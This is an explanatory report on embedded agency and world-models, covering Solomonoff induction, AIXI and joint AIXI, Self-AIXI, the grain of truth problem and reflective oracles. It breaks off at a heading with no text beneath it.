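# Embedded world-models: how an agent can model a world that contains it

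## Agents outside and inside the world they model

An embedded agent is part of the environment it models and acts on. People are embedded agents, and so is any robot that acts in the physical world. Much of the standard theory of rational belief and choice instead describes a dualistic agent, which stands outside its environment and interacts with it only through fixed inputs and outputs. A world-model is whatever an agent uses to represent the world and predict what will happen in it. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses the term "embedded world-models" for a group of problems that the standard theory leaves open, about how an agent can have a good world-model when the world is bigger than the agent and contains it.

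The survey illustrates the contrast with two characters. One of them, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so he can treat it as a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. He may be unsure which game it is, but for any given game he knows what each sequence of presses would do. He never has to think about himself, because his brain is not in the game and no move can damage or improve it. He can treat himself as indivisible and unchanging.

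Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to change. Nobody has handed her a function from actions to outcomes, and which action she takes is just one more fact about the environment. She is smaller than her world, so she cannot store a detailed copy of it. She can also tinker with herself, for better or worse. Demski and Garrabrant give four features of agents like her:

- they have no well-defined input and output channels;
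- they are smaller than their environment;
- they can reason about themselves and improve themselves;
- they consist of parts similar to the rest of the environment.

These features are connected. Emmy can improve herself because she is made of parts. A world much larger than Emmy has room for copies of her, and once there are copies, it is unclear where her outputs enter the world. Demski and Garrabrant sort these difficulties into four areas: decision theory, world-models, delegation to more capable successors, and conflict among an agent's own subsystems. This report is about world-models, and knowing in some detail how Alexei's work makes it easier to see what goes wrong with Emmy's.

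### How the agent outside learns

A hypothesis, in this theory, is an account of how the environment works that is definite enough to give every possible observation a probability. A prior is the probability an agent gives to each hypothesis before it has seen anything. Suppose a drawer holds two coins, one ordinary and one with heads on both sides, and someone takes a coin out at random. Each of the two hypotheses about that coin starts at 1/2. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of a hypothesis $h$ in the light of evidence $e$:

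$$P(h \mid e) = \frac{P(e \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(e)}$$

Here $P(h)$ is the prior, $P(e \mid h)$ is the probability of the evidence if $h$ is true, and $P(e)$ is the probability of the evidence averaged over all the hypotheses. After one toss that lands heads, the two-headed coin has probability $(1 \times 1/2) \div 3/4$, or 2/3. After three heads in a row, its probability is 8/9. A single tail permanently reduces its probability to zero. The rule only moves probability among hypotheses already on the list. If the coin is actually weighted to land heads 70% of the time, the agent will never reach that conclusion, however many tosses it sees.

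An agent that might face any environment needs a far longer list. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed one that includes everything a computer program could produce. A function is computable if some fixed, finite procedure gives its value for every input after finitely many steps. Multiplication is computable by the method taught in school. The standard example of an uncomputable problem is the halting problem, which is to determine, for any program, whether it will ever stop. A Turing machine is a simplified mathematical model of a computer, consisting of a finite table of instructions for reading and writing symbols on an unlimited tape. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine if its tape starts with a description of that machine, much as one laptop can run a spreadsheet or a chess program.

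The Solomonoff prior weights each program by the probability that coin flips, one per bit, would produce it as input to a universal machine. A program of $\ell$ bits has probability $2^{-\ell}$, which is 1/8 for three bits and about one in a thousand for ten. Each extra bit halves the weight, so simple explanations start with more weight than complicated ones. A program may also use further coin flips as a source of chance, so the list includes environments that behave randomly.

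Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, describes how an agent predicts with this prior. Each turn, the agent sees one bit. It discards every program whose output disagrees with the bits seen so far, then predicts the next bit using the weights of the remaining programs. Suppose only two programs remained (in reality, infinitely many would), a 10-bit program that prints 0 next and a 12-bit program that prints 1. The shorter program has four times the weight, so the agent gives 0 a probability of 0.8. Solomonoff showed in 1978 that if a computable probability distribution generates the bits, these predictions converge to the true probabilities.

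### AIXI

Solomonoff's agent only watches. In 2000 Marcus Hutter added actions and rewards, and the resulting ideal agent, AIXI, is the formal version of Alexei. At each time step it acts and then receives a percept, which consists of an observation $o$ and a reward $r$. Its action at step $k$ is

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \cdots + r_m] \sum_{q:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

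The formula is easiest to read from the right.

- $q$ is a program for an environment, $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits and $U$ is a universal Turing machine. The last sum takes in every program that, given the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$, puts out exactly the percepts $o_1 r_1$ to $o_m r_m$, and adds up the weights of those programs. Programs that contradict the agent's past drop out at this point.
- The square bracket holds the total reward from the present step $k$ to the final step $m$.
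- Each sum over $o$ and $r$ runs through the percepts that might come next, so the agent weighs every possible future by how probable the surviving programs make it.
- Each $\max$ stands for a later choice. AIXI assumes that when the time comes it will pick the best action given what it has seen by then.
- $\arg\max$ returns the action with the highest score, where $\max$ would return the score.

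Suppose AIXI is at its final step, with the same two programs left, and must choose between two buttons. In the 10-bit program's world, the left button gives a reward of 1 and the right button gives 0. In the 12-bit program's world, left gives 0 and right gives 3. The first world has probability 0.8 and the second 0.2, so the expected reward is 0.8 for left and 0.6 for right, and AIXI presses left. If right gave 5 in the 12-bit program's world, its expected reward would be 1.0, and AIXI would press right.

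In this formula, actions are inputs that $q$ receives from outside. Demski and Garrabrant compare AIXI's model of the environment to an object with a slot that the agent fits into. No program $q$ has to contain the agent, and none could contain it exactly, because every $q$ is computable and AIXI is not. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes AIXI as a "Cartesian dualist", after Descartes' division of mind from matter. AIXI adapts its actions to what it perceives, but it assumes that nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy for choosing them.

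Demski and Garrabrant object to AIXI because it explains rationality only by using an agent much bigger than the world it has to learn about. They don't object that nobody could run it, since they say outright that the answers they are after need not be runnable either. They want to understand Emmy as well as AIXI lets them understand Alexei.

A commenter under the blog version of *Embedded World-Models* objected that theories like Solomonoff's get all their content from a level above the agents they are used to judge. The ideal is to consult every practical strategy and follow the best, which is not itself practical. Any averaging over hypotheses that a real machine can manage already happens inside one of those strategies, so the ideal describes only the extra benefit of doing it uncomputably. Another reader compared this to chess, where no computer can search the full tree of moves, but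 programs play well with a shortened version of that search, looking a few moves ahead and then estimating the position. The first commenter answered that an ideal can be shortened in many ways, some good and some hopeless, and that the ideal gives no way to tell which are which. That seems right as far as it goes, and Demski and Garrabrant grant something close to it. On their view, AIXI sheds light on the part of real reasoning that roughly resembles Bayesian updating over a good enough list of hypotheses, but an embedded agent also has problems of a different kind.

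### Why an exact model does not fit

Suppose Emmy's memory holds a million bits and she tries to record the exact state of her world. Her memory is part of that world, so recording it alone takes all million bits and leaves none for the room she is standing in. Adding memory does not help, because she would have to record the new memory too. As Demski and Garrabrant put it, her self-model (the part of a world-model that represents the agent itself) would have to be as big as the whole of her.

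This count rules out a detailed copy but still allows a correct description, because a short description can specify something very large, as the rules of chess specify every possible game. If Emmy knew the true laws of physics and the exact starting state of the universe, she would have the right hypothesis but could work out only a small part of what follows from it. Demski and Garrabrant allow for this case, but the theory above does not cover it, because in that theory an agent that holds a hypothesis also knows what the hypothesis predicts.

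The same problem arises with time instead of memory. Soares imagines a limited Solomonoff predictor that considers only programs below a certain length that run for at most $t$ steps per turn. Running all of these programs takes the predictor more than $t$ steps per turn. A program that simulates the world containing the predictor therefore also needs more than $t$ steps per turn, so the predictor assigns probability zero to its own existence.

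Even a map small enough to fit in the territory can become wrong because it is there. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of a map of the final route of a road still under construction, where the builders will see the map and build a different route to prove it wrong. Alexei doesn't have this problem because nothing in his game can see his maps.

### The problems on the list

Demski and Garrabrant list seven problems under embedded world-models. The everyday examples below are only rough stand-ins for them.

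| Problem | What it is | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Realizability, or "grain of truth" where there are other agents | The real world may match none of the agent's hypotheses. | A detective works through three suspects when a fourth person did it. |
| Logical uncertainty | An agent can be unsure what follows from things it already believes. | Someone who knows arithmetic perfectly well still cannot say at a glance whether 8,633 is prime. (It is 89 × 97.) |
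| High-level models | An agent has to think in terms of tables and chairs, since it cannot track every particle. | Two people getting a sofa through a doorway think about the sofa and the doorway. |
| Multi-level models | An agent has several descriptions of one world, in different detail, and must move between them even when they clash. | A driver follows a motorway map, then a street plan, and the two disagree about a junction. |
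| Ontological crises | The things an agent cares about may be missing from a better model of the world. | A gardener who has sworn to pull up every weed learns that botany has no such category. |
| Naturalized induction | An agent has to learn a model of the world in which it appears itself. | A woman who sees fog in every room works out that her own glasses have steamed up. |
| Anthropic reasoning | An agent has to reason about how many copies of it exist, and may not know which one it is. | A guest wakes in one of a hotel's identical rooms. She knows the floor plan by heart and still does not know which room is hers. |

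In this literature, an ontology is the set of objects, states or variables in which a world-model is written, so an ontological crisis occurs when an agent gives up the ontology in which it stated its goal. Naturalized induction usually uses a bridge hypothesis, which links the agent's experiences to physical states in its model. The hotel guest has self-locating uncertainty, which can remain even when an agent knows everything about the world as a whole.

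### Where the agenda came from

MIRI was working on several of these problems before it used the phrase "embedded agency". In December 2014 it released a technical agenda titled *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, according to its *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). The agenda was later renamed *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. In it, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) put "realistic world-models" first among their topics in reliable agent design. They asked which possible realities an agent should consider, how to weight them, and how to score the agent's performance. Solomonoff had answered all three questions for an agent outside its environment. For an agent inside its environment, they listed naturalized induction as an open technical problem, along with ontology identification, the task of finding the things a goal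 mentions within a given world-model. Soares's paper on these two problems came out the next year.

Alexei and Emmy first appeared in the autumn of 2018, in a series of hand-drawn blog posts that ended on 8 November with MIRI's *Embedded Curiosities* (2018). A lightly rewritten version appeared on the preprint server arXiv in early 2019, and Demski and Garrabrant substantially updated all versions in August 2020, according to MIRI's *Embedded Agency* page.

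The field is still small. A five-day conference on the mathematics of agency, planned for March 2026 at Carnegie Mellon University, was expected to have about 35 attendees (Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2025, *Announcing*). Some recent work returns to AIXI. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures* analyses "joint AIXI", the most direct way of turning AIXI into an embedded agent, which earlier writers had usually assumed, without proof, would fail. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) deals with agents that learn alongside one another. If AIXI's environment contains a second AIXI, the true environment is outside the class that the first one considers. In *Math for AI Safety*, a survey meant to recruit mathematicians, Levine (2026) asks whether two models that predict equally well must have translatable internal variables, and cites Wentworth and Lorell's "natural latents"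 and Eisenstat's "condensation" as early attempts at an answer. For uncertainty about unproved statements, he turns to logical induction (Garrabrant and colleagues, 2016).

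## A universal predictor that must predict its own actions

Realizability is the assumption that the agent's prior gives the true environment nonzero probability. It rules out cases like the agent that knew only of an ordinary coin and a two-headed one, and so could never learn that its coin landed heads 70% of the time. Solomonoff's convergence theorem depends on this assumption, since it covers only data from a computable distribution. Realizability is especially doubtful for an embedded agent, because the agent itself produces some of the data it must explain, and not even AIXI has a hypothesis that describes its own behaviour.

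### Ten bits at most

One guarantee holds with or without realizability. Suppose a forecaster gives probability $p$ to what then happens, and count this as a loss of $\log_2(1/p)$ bits. A forecaster who was certain and right loses nothing, one who said 1/2 loses 1 bit, and one who said 1/4 loses 2. Losses over a sequence add up, because the probabilities multiply. A Bayesian agent with prior $\pi$ gives a whole sequence of evidence $e$ the probability

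$$P(e) = \sum_{h} \pi(h)\,h(e) \;\geq\; \pi(h)\,h(e)$$

where $h(e)$ is the probability of the sequence according to hypothesis $h$. The inequality holds for every $h$ on the list, because a sum of positive terms is at least as large as any one of them. Taking logarithms turns it into a statement about losses:

$$\log_2\frac{1}{P(e)} \;\leq\; \log_2\frac{1}{h(e)} + \log_2\frac{1}{\pi(h)}$$

If $h$ has a prior of 1/1024, the last term is 10, so the agent's total loss exceeds that of $h$ by at most 10 bits, however long the sequence runs.

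Suppose this $h$ predicts every bit correctly and with certainty, while all the other hypotheses treat each bit as a fair toss. At first the agent does hardly better than guessing. After ten bits its total loss is about 9, and the probability it assigns to $h$ has risen from 1/1024 to about 1/2. After twenty bits that probability is 99.9%, and the agent will lose almost nothing more.

The derivation does not require any hypothesis to be true. Demski and Garrabrant describe the hypotheses as experts and the agent's probabilities as its trust in them. On this view, the agent comes to copy a good expert before its losses exceed the bound. Under the Solomonoff prior, the experts include every computable predictor, so Demski and Garrabrant say that AIXI only has to assume that every rival predictor is computable, not that the world is.

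The guarantee covers predictive accuracy and nothing else. Without realizability, according to Demski and Garrabrant, several other things can go wrong:

- The agent's probabilities may swing back and forth forever.
- They may be uncalibrated, so that events it calls 70% likely do not happen 70% of the time.
- Its estimates of simple statistics, such as an average, may be arbitrarily bad.
- So may its estimates of latent variables, which a model posits to explain observations but which nobody observes directly.
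- It may fail to work out what causes what.

Good prediction also doesn't guarantee good action. The known optimality results for AIXI's actions all assume realizability. One of them is nearly trivial, because AIXI obtains the highest expected reward when the environment is drawn from the Solomonoff prior, which is more or less how Hutter defined it. A stronger result is that a modified AIXI that acts somewhat at random does as well as possible in the long run in any environment that a Turing machine with access to coin flips could produce.

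### A fair coin and two wrong hypotheses

A small example shows several of these failures together. A coin is fair, but an agent considers only two possibilities, that it lands heads 1/3 or 2/3 of the time, and gives each a probability of 1/2.

A head is twice as probable under the 2/3 hypothesis as under the 1/3 hypothesis, so each head doubles the odds in favour of 2/3 and each tail halves them. The odds therefore depend only on the lead of heads over tails, and after five heads and two tails they are 8 to 1. Because the coin is fair, this lead is a random walk that goes up or down by one with equal chance at every flip.

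When one side leads by ten, the odds are 1,024 to 1 and the agent is 99.9% sure of a false hypothesis. A fair coin takes 100 flips on average to produce such a lead. After 10,000 flips the typical lead is about 80, which puts the odds at around $10^{24}$ to 1. But the lead is a random walk, which returns to zero infinitely often with probability one, so the agent will eventually lose its near-certainty and become just as sure of the other hypothesis. The average wait between these reversals is infinite, so the agent can hold one false belief for a very long time before switching to the other.

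The agent's forecasts are nearly always close to 1/3 or 2/3. They are correct only when it has seen equally many heads and tails, because it then gives equal weight to its two wrong hypotheses and their errors cancel. Over 10,000 flips, its total loss is typically about 800 bits higher than that of someone who knows the coin is fair. The guarantee still holds, since the agent's loss is never more than 1 bit above that of either hypothesis, but both hypotheses predict the coin badly.

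If the coin landed heads 55% of the time, the lead would drift upwards and the agent would settle permanently on 2/3, which is the wrong probability.

Adding the fair coin to the list of hypotheses fixes the problem, but adding a missing hypothesis is harder when it describes the agent doing the predicting.

### Joint AIXI

AIXI's hypotheses take its actions as inputs and predict only percepts. Joint AIXI instead treats actions and percepts as a single sequence and applies the universal distribution to all of it. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, an early exposition of AIXI, listed this idea as something to explore, and Wyeth and Hutter analyse it in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*.

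In joint AIXI a hypothesis gains weight by predicting what the agent does as well as what the agent sees. When joint AIXI considers an action $a_t$ after a history $x$, the weight of hypothesis $\nu_i$ becomes

$$\frac{w_i\,\nu_i(x\,a_t)}{\sum_j w_j\,\nu_j(x\,a_t)}$$

where $w_i$ is its prior weight and $\nu_i(x\,a_t)$ is the probability it gives to the whole history followed by that action. Suppose two hypotheses are level. According to one, the agent presses the left button with probability 0.9 and the button pays 1. According to the other, the agent presses it with probability 0.1 and it pays nothing. AIXI would put the expected reward of pressing left at 0.5. Joint AIXI, supposing that it presses left, shifts its weights to 0.9 and 0.1 and arrives at 0.9. It treats its own action as a clue to what kind of world it is in. Decision theorists call this evidential decision theory, which rates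 an action by what it is evidence for, and not only by what it brings about.

No hypothesis on AIXI's list describes how AIXI itself chooses. Each hypothesis is a process whose probabilities a computer can approximate from below, by running more programs for longer and adding up their contributions. To choose between two actions, AIXI must compare their expected rewards, which depend on infinite sums of this kind, and a computer cannot in general determine when the comparison is settled. AIXI's choices therefore belong to a harder class of uncomputable problems than any of its hypotheses, and joint AIXI has the same mismatch. Soares's time-limited predictor was similarly missing from its own list, because it needed more time than it allowed its hypotheses.

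The agent's history thus comes partly from a source outside its hypotheses, as with the fair coin. Wyeth and Hutter found no useful guarantee about the actions, so they assumed the worst case, in which an adversary picks them, and asked whether joint AIXI would still learn to predict its percepts.

### An environment that copies the action

A universal predictor that must also predict its own actions may fail to learn even one of the simplest environments. In this environment, the agent chooses 0 or 1 at each step, receives that number as its reward, and observes nothing else. For some sequences of actions, the predictor's joint distribution over actions and rewards never comes to reliably assign a probability near 1 to the reward equaling the action.

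The mathematics comes from Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane's *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (2011). They considered sequences in which every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits can be anything. They write that any child would soon see the pattern. Their own motive was classification, where the labels of a set of images follow a simple rule but the images themselves need not. It had been an open question for six years whether Solomonoff's predictor would find such a pattern.

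The failure depends on programs that stop, or that run forever without printing anything more. Because of them, the universal distribution's probabilities for 0 and 1 add up to less than one. The remainder is the probability that the sequence has ended, and an adversary can exploit this.

1. Fix a number $n$ and start with an empty string.
2. Keep improving the estimates of how much weight the universal distribution gives to each continuation. Whenever one continuation turns out to have a weight above $2^{-n}$, add the opposite bit to the string.
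3. Each addition throws away more than $2^{-n}$ of the weight, so the process adds only finitely many bits. When it has added the last one, the two possible continuations together weigh at most $2^{1-n}$.

The finished string still has a fairly large weight, because a short program that follows these steps produces it. The program needs to contain little more than the number $n$, so the string's weight is at least about $1/n^2$, up to a constant factor. For $n = 30$, $1/n^2$ is 1/900, while the continuations weigh less than one part in 500 million. The program prints the string and then searches forever for the next bit without finding one. The universal distribution therefore assigns a probability of almost 1 to the sequence being over, and the adversary continues with another string. Lattimore and colleagues joined such strings together, with $n$ rising, and wrote every bit twice. On the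 resulting sequence, the probability of the repeated bit keeps falling below 1 by at least a fixed amount.

It also never falls below some positive constant, so choosing the more likely bit would still eventually give the right answer. But the shortfalls accumulate. Wyeth and Hutter show that the probability joint AIXI's distribution gives to the whole sequence of correct rewards shrinks to zero, so its loss on the rewards grows without limit. By contrast, ordinary AIXI has the copying environment on its list. If that environment had a prior of 1/1024, AIXI's loss would never exceed 10 bits.

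This is consistent with the bounded-loss guarantee. For joint AIXI, the bound applies to the total loss on actions and percepts, so the distribution can predict percepts badly as long as it predicts actions well enough to compensate. Predicting percepts matters more to an agent, since it chooses the actions itself.

### Repairing the distribution

Normalizing the distribution, as Solomonoff himself preferred, removes the problem in this environment. Normalizing divides the probabilities of the possible next symbols by their sum, so that no probability remains for an ending. If the distribution gives 0.3 to the repeated bit, 0.001 to the other bit and the rest to an ending, the normalized probability of the repeated bit is 0.3/0.301, or about 0.997. Lattimore and colleagues proved that the normalized predictor eventually learns any pattern that a program can check and that holds without exception,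 whatever the rest of the sequence does. In outline, a program that breaks the pattern matters only as a description of a finite string that stops at its first mistake, and the share of the weight on such descriptions shrinks toward zero. They were surprised that normalization mattered, since other results in the field did not seem to depend on it.

For joint AIXI, this means that the normalized distribution learns every deterministic environment in Hutter's class, even when an adversary picks the actions, provided the history is infinite. Nobody has shown the same for environments that involve chance, such as a button that pays out 70% of the time. Lattimore and colleagues listed the question as open in 2011. Wyeth and Hutter still had no answer in 2025, but they thought the positive result probably would not extend to these environments. Nobody has proved how fast the distribution learns,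 either.

Joint AIXI picks its own actions when it runs, so it may never choose the harmful sequences behind the negative result, which are uncomputable and rather contrived. In the copying environment, for example, an agent that settled into choosing 1 every time would produce a string of ones, which the universal distribution learns easily. The theorem shows that no guarantee can hold for every sequence of actions, but whether joint AIXI behaves well in reasonable environments remains unknown.

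In an aside, Wyeth and Hutter describe another mixture that avoids the counterexample. It converts each joint hypothesis into an environment before averaging, so a hypothesis gains weight only by predicting percepts well. They show that this mixture gives any sequence of percepts at least a fixed fraction of the probability that AIXI's mixture gives it, so its loss in the copying environment is also bounded.

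### Self-AIXI

Another design, Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, keeps the agent and its environment separate but gives the agent a model of each. The agent maintains one weighted mixture of possible environments and another of possible policies, any of which might be its own. It reweights the policies by how well each predicted its past actions, as *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) explains. It rates each action by working out what would follow if the policy mixture chose its later actions and the environment mixture determined the results. It then takes the action with the highest rating.

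Self-AIXI replaces the $\max$ for each later choice in AIXI's formula with a forecast of what it will do. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) suggests that human planning is arguably similar, since people make plans without knowing which strategy they will end up following.

An agent that predicts its own future actions can make a mistake that it would avoid by planning them. Suppose an agent can take a sure reward of 0.6 or enter a room with two buttons, one of which gives a reward of 1 and the other nothing, and it knows which is which. AIXI plans to press the good button, so it values the room at 1 and enters. Self-AIXI may start with a self-model that presses either button with equal probability, so it values the room at 0.5 and takes the sure reward. It would have pressed the good button inside the room, but because it never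 enters, it never gets the evidence that would correct its self-model.

Catt and colleagues argued that Self-AIXI eventually performs as well as possible. Their proof relied on assumptions that Kim and Lee call unjustified in *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026), where they credit Wyeth with the observation. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* contains a proof that Self-AIXI does not always converge to AIXI. An agent that looks only a fixed number of steps ahead and relies on its self-model after that can miss the best policy in some computable environment.

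Kim and Lee modify the agent so that it acts at random a small fraction of the time. In the example above, a random move would sometimes take it into the room, where it would see itself press the good button and revise its self-model. They prove that the modified agent gets within a small margin of the best possible value, and the margin depends on how often it explores. The proof still assumes realizability, meaning that the agent's hypotheses include both the true environment and its own real policy.

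Self-AIXI also assumes that agent and environment are independent, so it does not treat its own actions as evidence about which environment it is in. Wyeth and Hutter point out that this assumption makes it less general than joint AIXI. The assumption avoids the problem in the copying environment, but it does not hold in a world that contains a copy of the agent or someone who can predict it well.

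### Can an ideal guide an agent that falls short of it?

All these agents are uncomputable or close to it, so they are open to the complaint that using theories like Solomonoff's means judging agents from a level above them. The writer nostalgebraist made this complaint in the comments on the 2018 post and reposted it as *When does rationality-as-search have nontrivial implications?* Let $S$ be the set of practical strategies, and let $R$ be the rule of finding and following the best of them. $R$ does very well, but only trivially, because it can draw on every strategy in $S$ and is usually not in $S$ itself. In Solomonoff's theory, $S$ contains the computable strategies and $R$ is uncomputable. In logical induction, a method for giving probabilities to unproved statements, $S$ contains the strategies that run in a reasonable time and $R$ takes longer.

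Joint AIXI has a related difficulty when it acts. The universal distribution belongs to the class it averages over, but the procedure of choosing the best action under that distribution does not, so the agent's hypotheses leave out its own behaviour. nostalgebraist concludes that "a theory like this, except for embedded agents" is not something anyone can reasonably want. A strong chess player might make the same moves as someone who consulted every player in the world and weighted their advice by past results, but the strong player consults nobody, so calling their play an approximation to that procedure does not explain it.

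One commenter on *Embedded World-Models* compared this to wanting airplanes without fluid dynamics, and gave an example from computer vision. Working out how a depth camera has moved is very hard if an engineer starts from the ideal formulation. If the engineer assumes that two successive scans differ mainly by a simple geometric transformation, a method that needs little computation is enough, and when it fails, the engineer has a list of assumptions to check. nostalgebraist replied that an ideal can be approximated well or badly, and that the ideal does not show which approximations are good. He illustrated this with infinite series for π. The series 4 − 4/3 + 4/5 − … gives 3.04 after ten terms, while one of Ramanujan's is correct to six decimal places after one term.

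Demski and Garrabrant defend idealized models with a story about a programmer who complains that nobody could run a theorist's model. The theorist answers that the model is meant to explain something that also happens in programs people run. Demski and Garrabrant agree with the theorist, but add that what makes a model impossible to run can also make it too different from what it is meant to explain.

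Each side seems right about a different part of the theory. The bounded-loss inequality doesn't require an infinite list, so if a laptop averages 1,024 weather forecasts, the average will never do much worse than the best of them. nostalgebraist could accept this, since averaging is one more practical strategy and the inequality doesn't determine which forecasts to include. The objection is much stronger for self-prediction. AIXI can leave itself out of its world-model because it is more powerful than anything it models, an advantage no embedded agent has.

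### A self-model changes what it has to predict

*One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) raises the question of whether AIXI is self-aware in the technical sense of having and using a model of itself, including aspects of its own algorithm. AIXI does not need such a self-model to choose its actions. Joint AIXI predicts its own actions but has no separate part that represents the agent. Self-AIXI has a self-model in the full sense, and needs its own policy to be among the policies it considers.

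That is harder than adding a fair coin to a list, because the coin behaves the same way whatever the agent believes about it, while the agent's policy depends on its self-model. Adding a policy to the list can change how the agent acts, and the added policy may then no longer be the one it follows. The agent needs a list that still contains its policy after the list has affected the agent's behavior. Such lists exist for idealized agents with access to a reflective oracle, which the next section explains.

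An agent without a world-model still has this problem. Kim and Lee also describe AIQI, an agent that has no model of its environment and doesn't plan. It only predicts, from experience, how much reward will follow each action. But that reward depends on AIQI's later actions, which depend on its predictions, so it too needs a hypothesis that is true of the agent itself.

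## Two agents that predict each other

In matching pennies, two players, Ann and Bob, each choose heads or tails. Ann wins a dollar if the choices match, and Bob wins it if they differ. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) suppose that both players are computer programs with unlimited computing power, and that each knows the exact state of the world, including the other's source code. Neither program uses randomness, so each one's choice is fixed, and it seems that each should be able to work out what the other will do.

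If Ann wins by matching Bob's choice of heads or tails, and Bob wins by choosing differently, they can't both predict each other and make the winning choice. If Ann is going to choose heads and Bob foresees this, he chooses tails. If Ann foresees that, she chooses tails too, which contradicts the starting assumption. Starting from tails leads to the same contradiction. If each player tries to predict the other by running the other's program, Ann's program runs a copy of Bob's, which runs a copy of Ann's, and so on, and neither ever makes a move. Giving both players a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reveals whether any ordinary program will stop, doesn't help either. Ann could then predict an ordinary program but not, in general, one that consults a halting oracle, as Bob's now can.

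The usual answer in game theory is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only their own. The only Nash equilibrium of matching pennies is for both players to toss a fair coin. But classical game theory starts with an explicit list of players and treats them as special objects, whereas in the real world, as Fallenstein and colleagues point out, players are physical things, just as rocks and clouds are. The theory also doesn't explain how a player who starts out uncertain would come to expect that equilibrium.

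### A prior that cannot contain its opponent

A Bayesian player can begin with a list of strategies the opponent might be using and learn from what happens, without working out the opponent's move in advance. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) starts from a theorem about infinitely repeated games that Kalai and Lehrer proved in 1993. If all the players give positive probability to the strategies the others use, and always act optimally given their beliefs, their play comes arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium. The condition on beliefs is called a grain of truth, and it is the form realizability takes when the environment contains other agents.

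In matching pennies, two deterministic players can't both give the other's actual strategy a positive prior probability. Suppose Ann gives Bob's actual strategy a prior probability of 1/1024, and he does the same for hers. Both care only about the current round, so Ann plays the side she thinks Bob is more likely to choose, and Bob plays the opposite of the side he thinks Ann is more likely to choose. Each has a fixed rule for ties. Whoever loses a round gave the other player's actual move a probability of 1/2 or less, which is a prediction loss of at least 1 bit. After 21 rounds, their combined prediction loss would be at least 21 bits. But the bounded-loss inequality from the last section limits each player's total to 10 bits, so their combined loss can't exceed 20.

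The two programs can play a 21st round, so the assumption about their priors must be false. At least one player's list leaves out the other's strategy. Smaller priors only postpone the contradiction. If each player gave the other's strategy a probability of $2^{-1000}$, the contradiction would come at round 2,001. These two players can't both include the other's strategy in their priors, however small a probability they give it.

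*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains that adding the missing strategy causes the same problem that Self-AIXI has with its own policy, except that there are now two lists. If Ann adds Bob's strategy to her list, her choices may change, and Bob's list may not contain her new strategy. Ann and Bob need lists that already contain the best responses to those same lists. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies with this property.

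Some small classes of strategies do contain the best responses to beliefs over them. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose the game repeats forever, and each player's list contains only strategies that cooperate until some set round, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. The best response to any beliefs over this list is also on the list. As Leike and colleagues note, this stops being true if the list also includes TitForTat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. Suppose Ann defects and Bob then defects too. He might be punishing her forever, or he might be playing TitForTat, in which case he would cooperate again after she cooperated once. If she is patient enough, it is worth cooperating once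 to find out, but no strategy on the list answers a defection by cooperating.

Nachbar (1997) and Foster and Young (2001) proved more general impossibility results, identifying properties that no class with a grain of truth can have all at once. For a long time the only known solutions were toy examples like this one.

The argument about matching pennies requires both players to be deterministic. If Bob tosses a fair coin, Ann loses 1 bit per round even when she has the right hypothesis about him, and no contradiction follows. But a player who maximizes expected reward has no reason to toss a coin unless the two options are exactly equal in value.

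### An oracle that may answer at random

Fallenstein and colleagues introduced a device that randomizes in exactly these cases. A reflective oracle takes a program $M$ and a fraction $p$, and answers the question of whether $M$ outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$. It is reflective because $M$ may itself consult the same oracle. For programs that always stop and output 0 or 1, the rules are:

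- If $M$ outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$, the oracle must answer 1, meaning yes.
- If the probability is less than $p$, it must answer 0.
- If the probability is exactly $p$, it may give either answer, and may choose between them at random with any odds.

The obvious problem for such an oracle is a program that queries it about the program's own output and then does the opposite. A standard result in computability theory lets a program refer to its own source code, so let $M$ query whether $M$ outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then output 0 if the answer is 1 and 1 if the answer is 0. Let $q$ be the probability that the oracle answers 1. Then $M$ outputs 1 with probability $1-q$, and there are three cases.

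1. If $1-q > 1/2$, the oracle must always answer 1, so $q = 1$. But then $1-q = 0$, which is not greater than 1/2.
2. If $1-q < 1/2$, the oracle must always answer 0, so $q = 0$. But then $1-q = 1$, which is not less than 1/2.
3. If $1-q = 1/2$, the oracle may randomize as it likes, and $q = 1/2$ is consistent.

Every reflective oracle must therefore answer this question with a fair coin toss, and the program outputs 0 and 1 equally often. With a threshold of 0.3 instead, the same reasoning would give $q = 0.7$, and $M$ would output 1 exactly 30% of the time.

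The program can still estimate its own probability of outputting 1 to any precision by repeated halving, asking first about 1/2, then about 1/4 or 3/4, and so on. But it can't establish with certainty that the probability is exactly 1/2, which it would have to do to escape.

The oracle's rules are slightly looser for programs that may run forever. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.3, and otherwise never stops. The oracle must answer 1 for any $p$ below 0.5 and 0 for any $p$ above 0.7, but it may give either answer between those values. In effect, it divides the missing 0.2 between the two outputs. The adversary in the last section exploited a similar missing probability against joint AIXI, which normalization removed.

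### Why such an oracle exists

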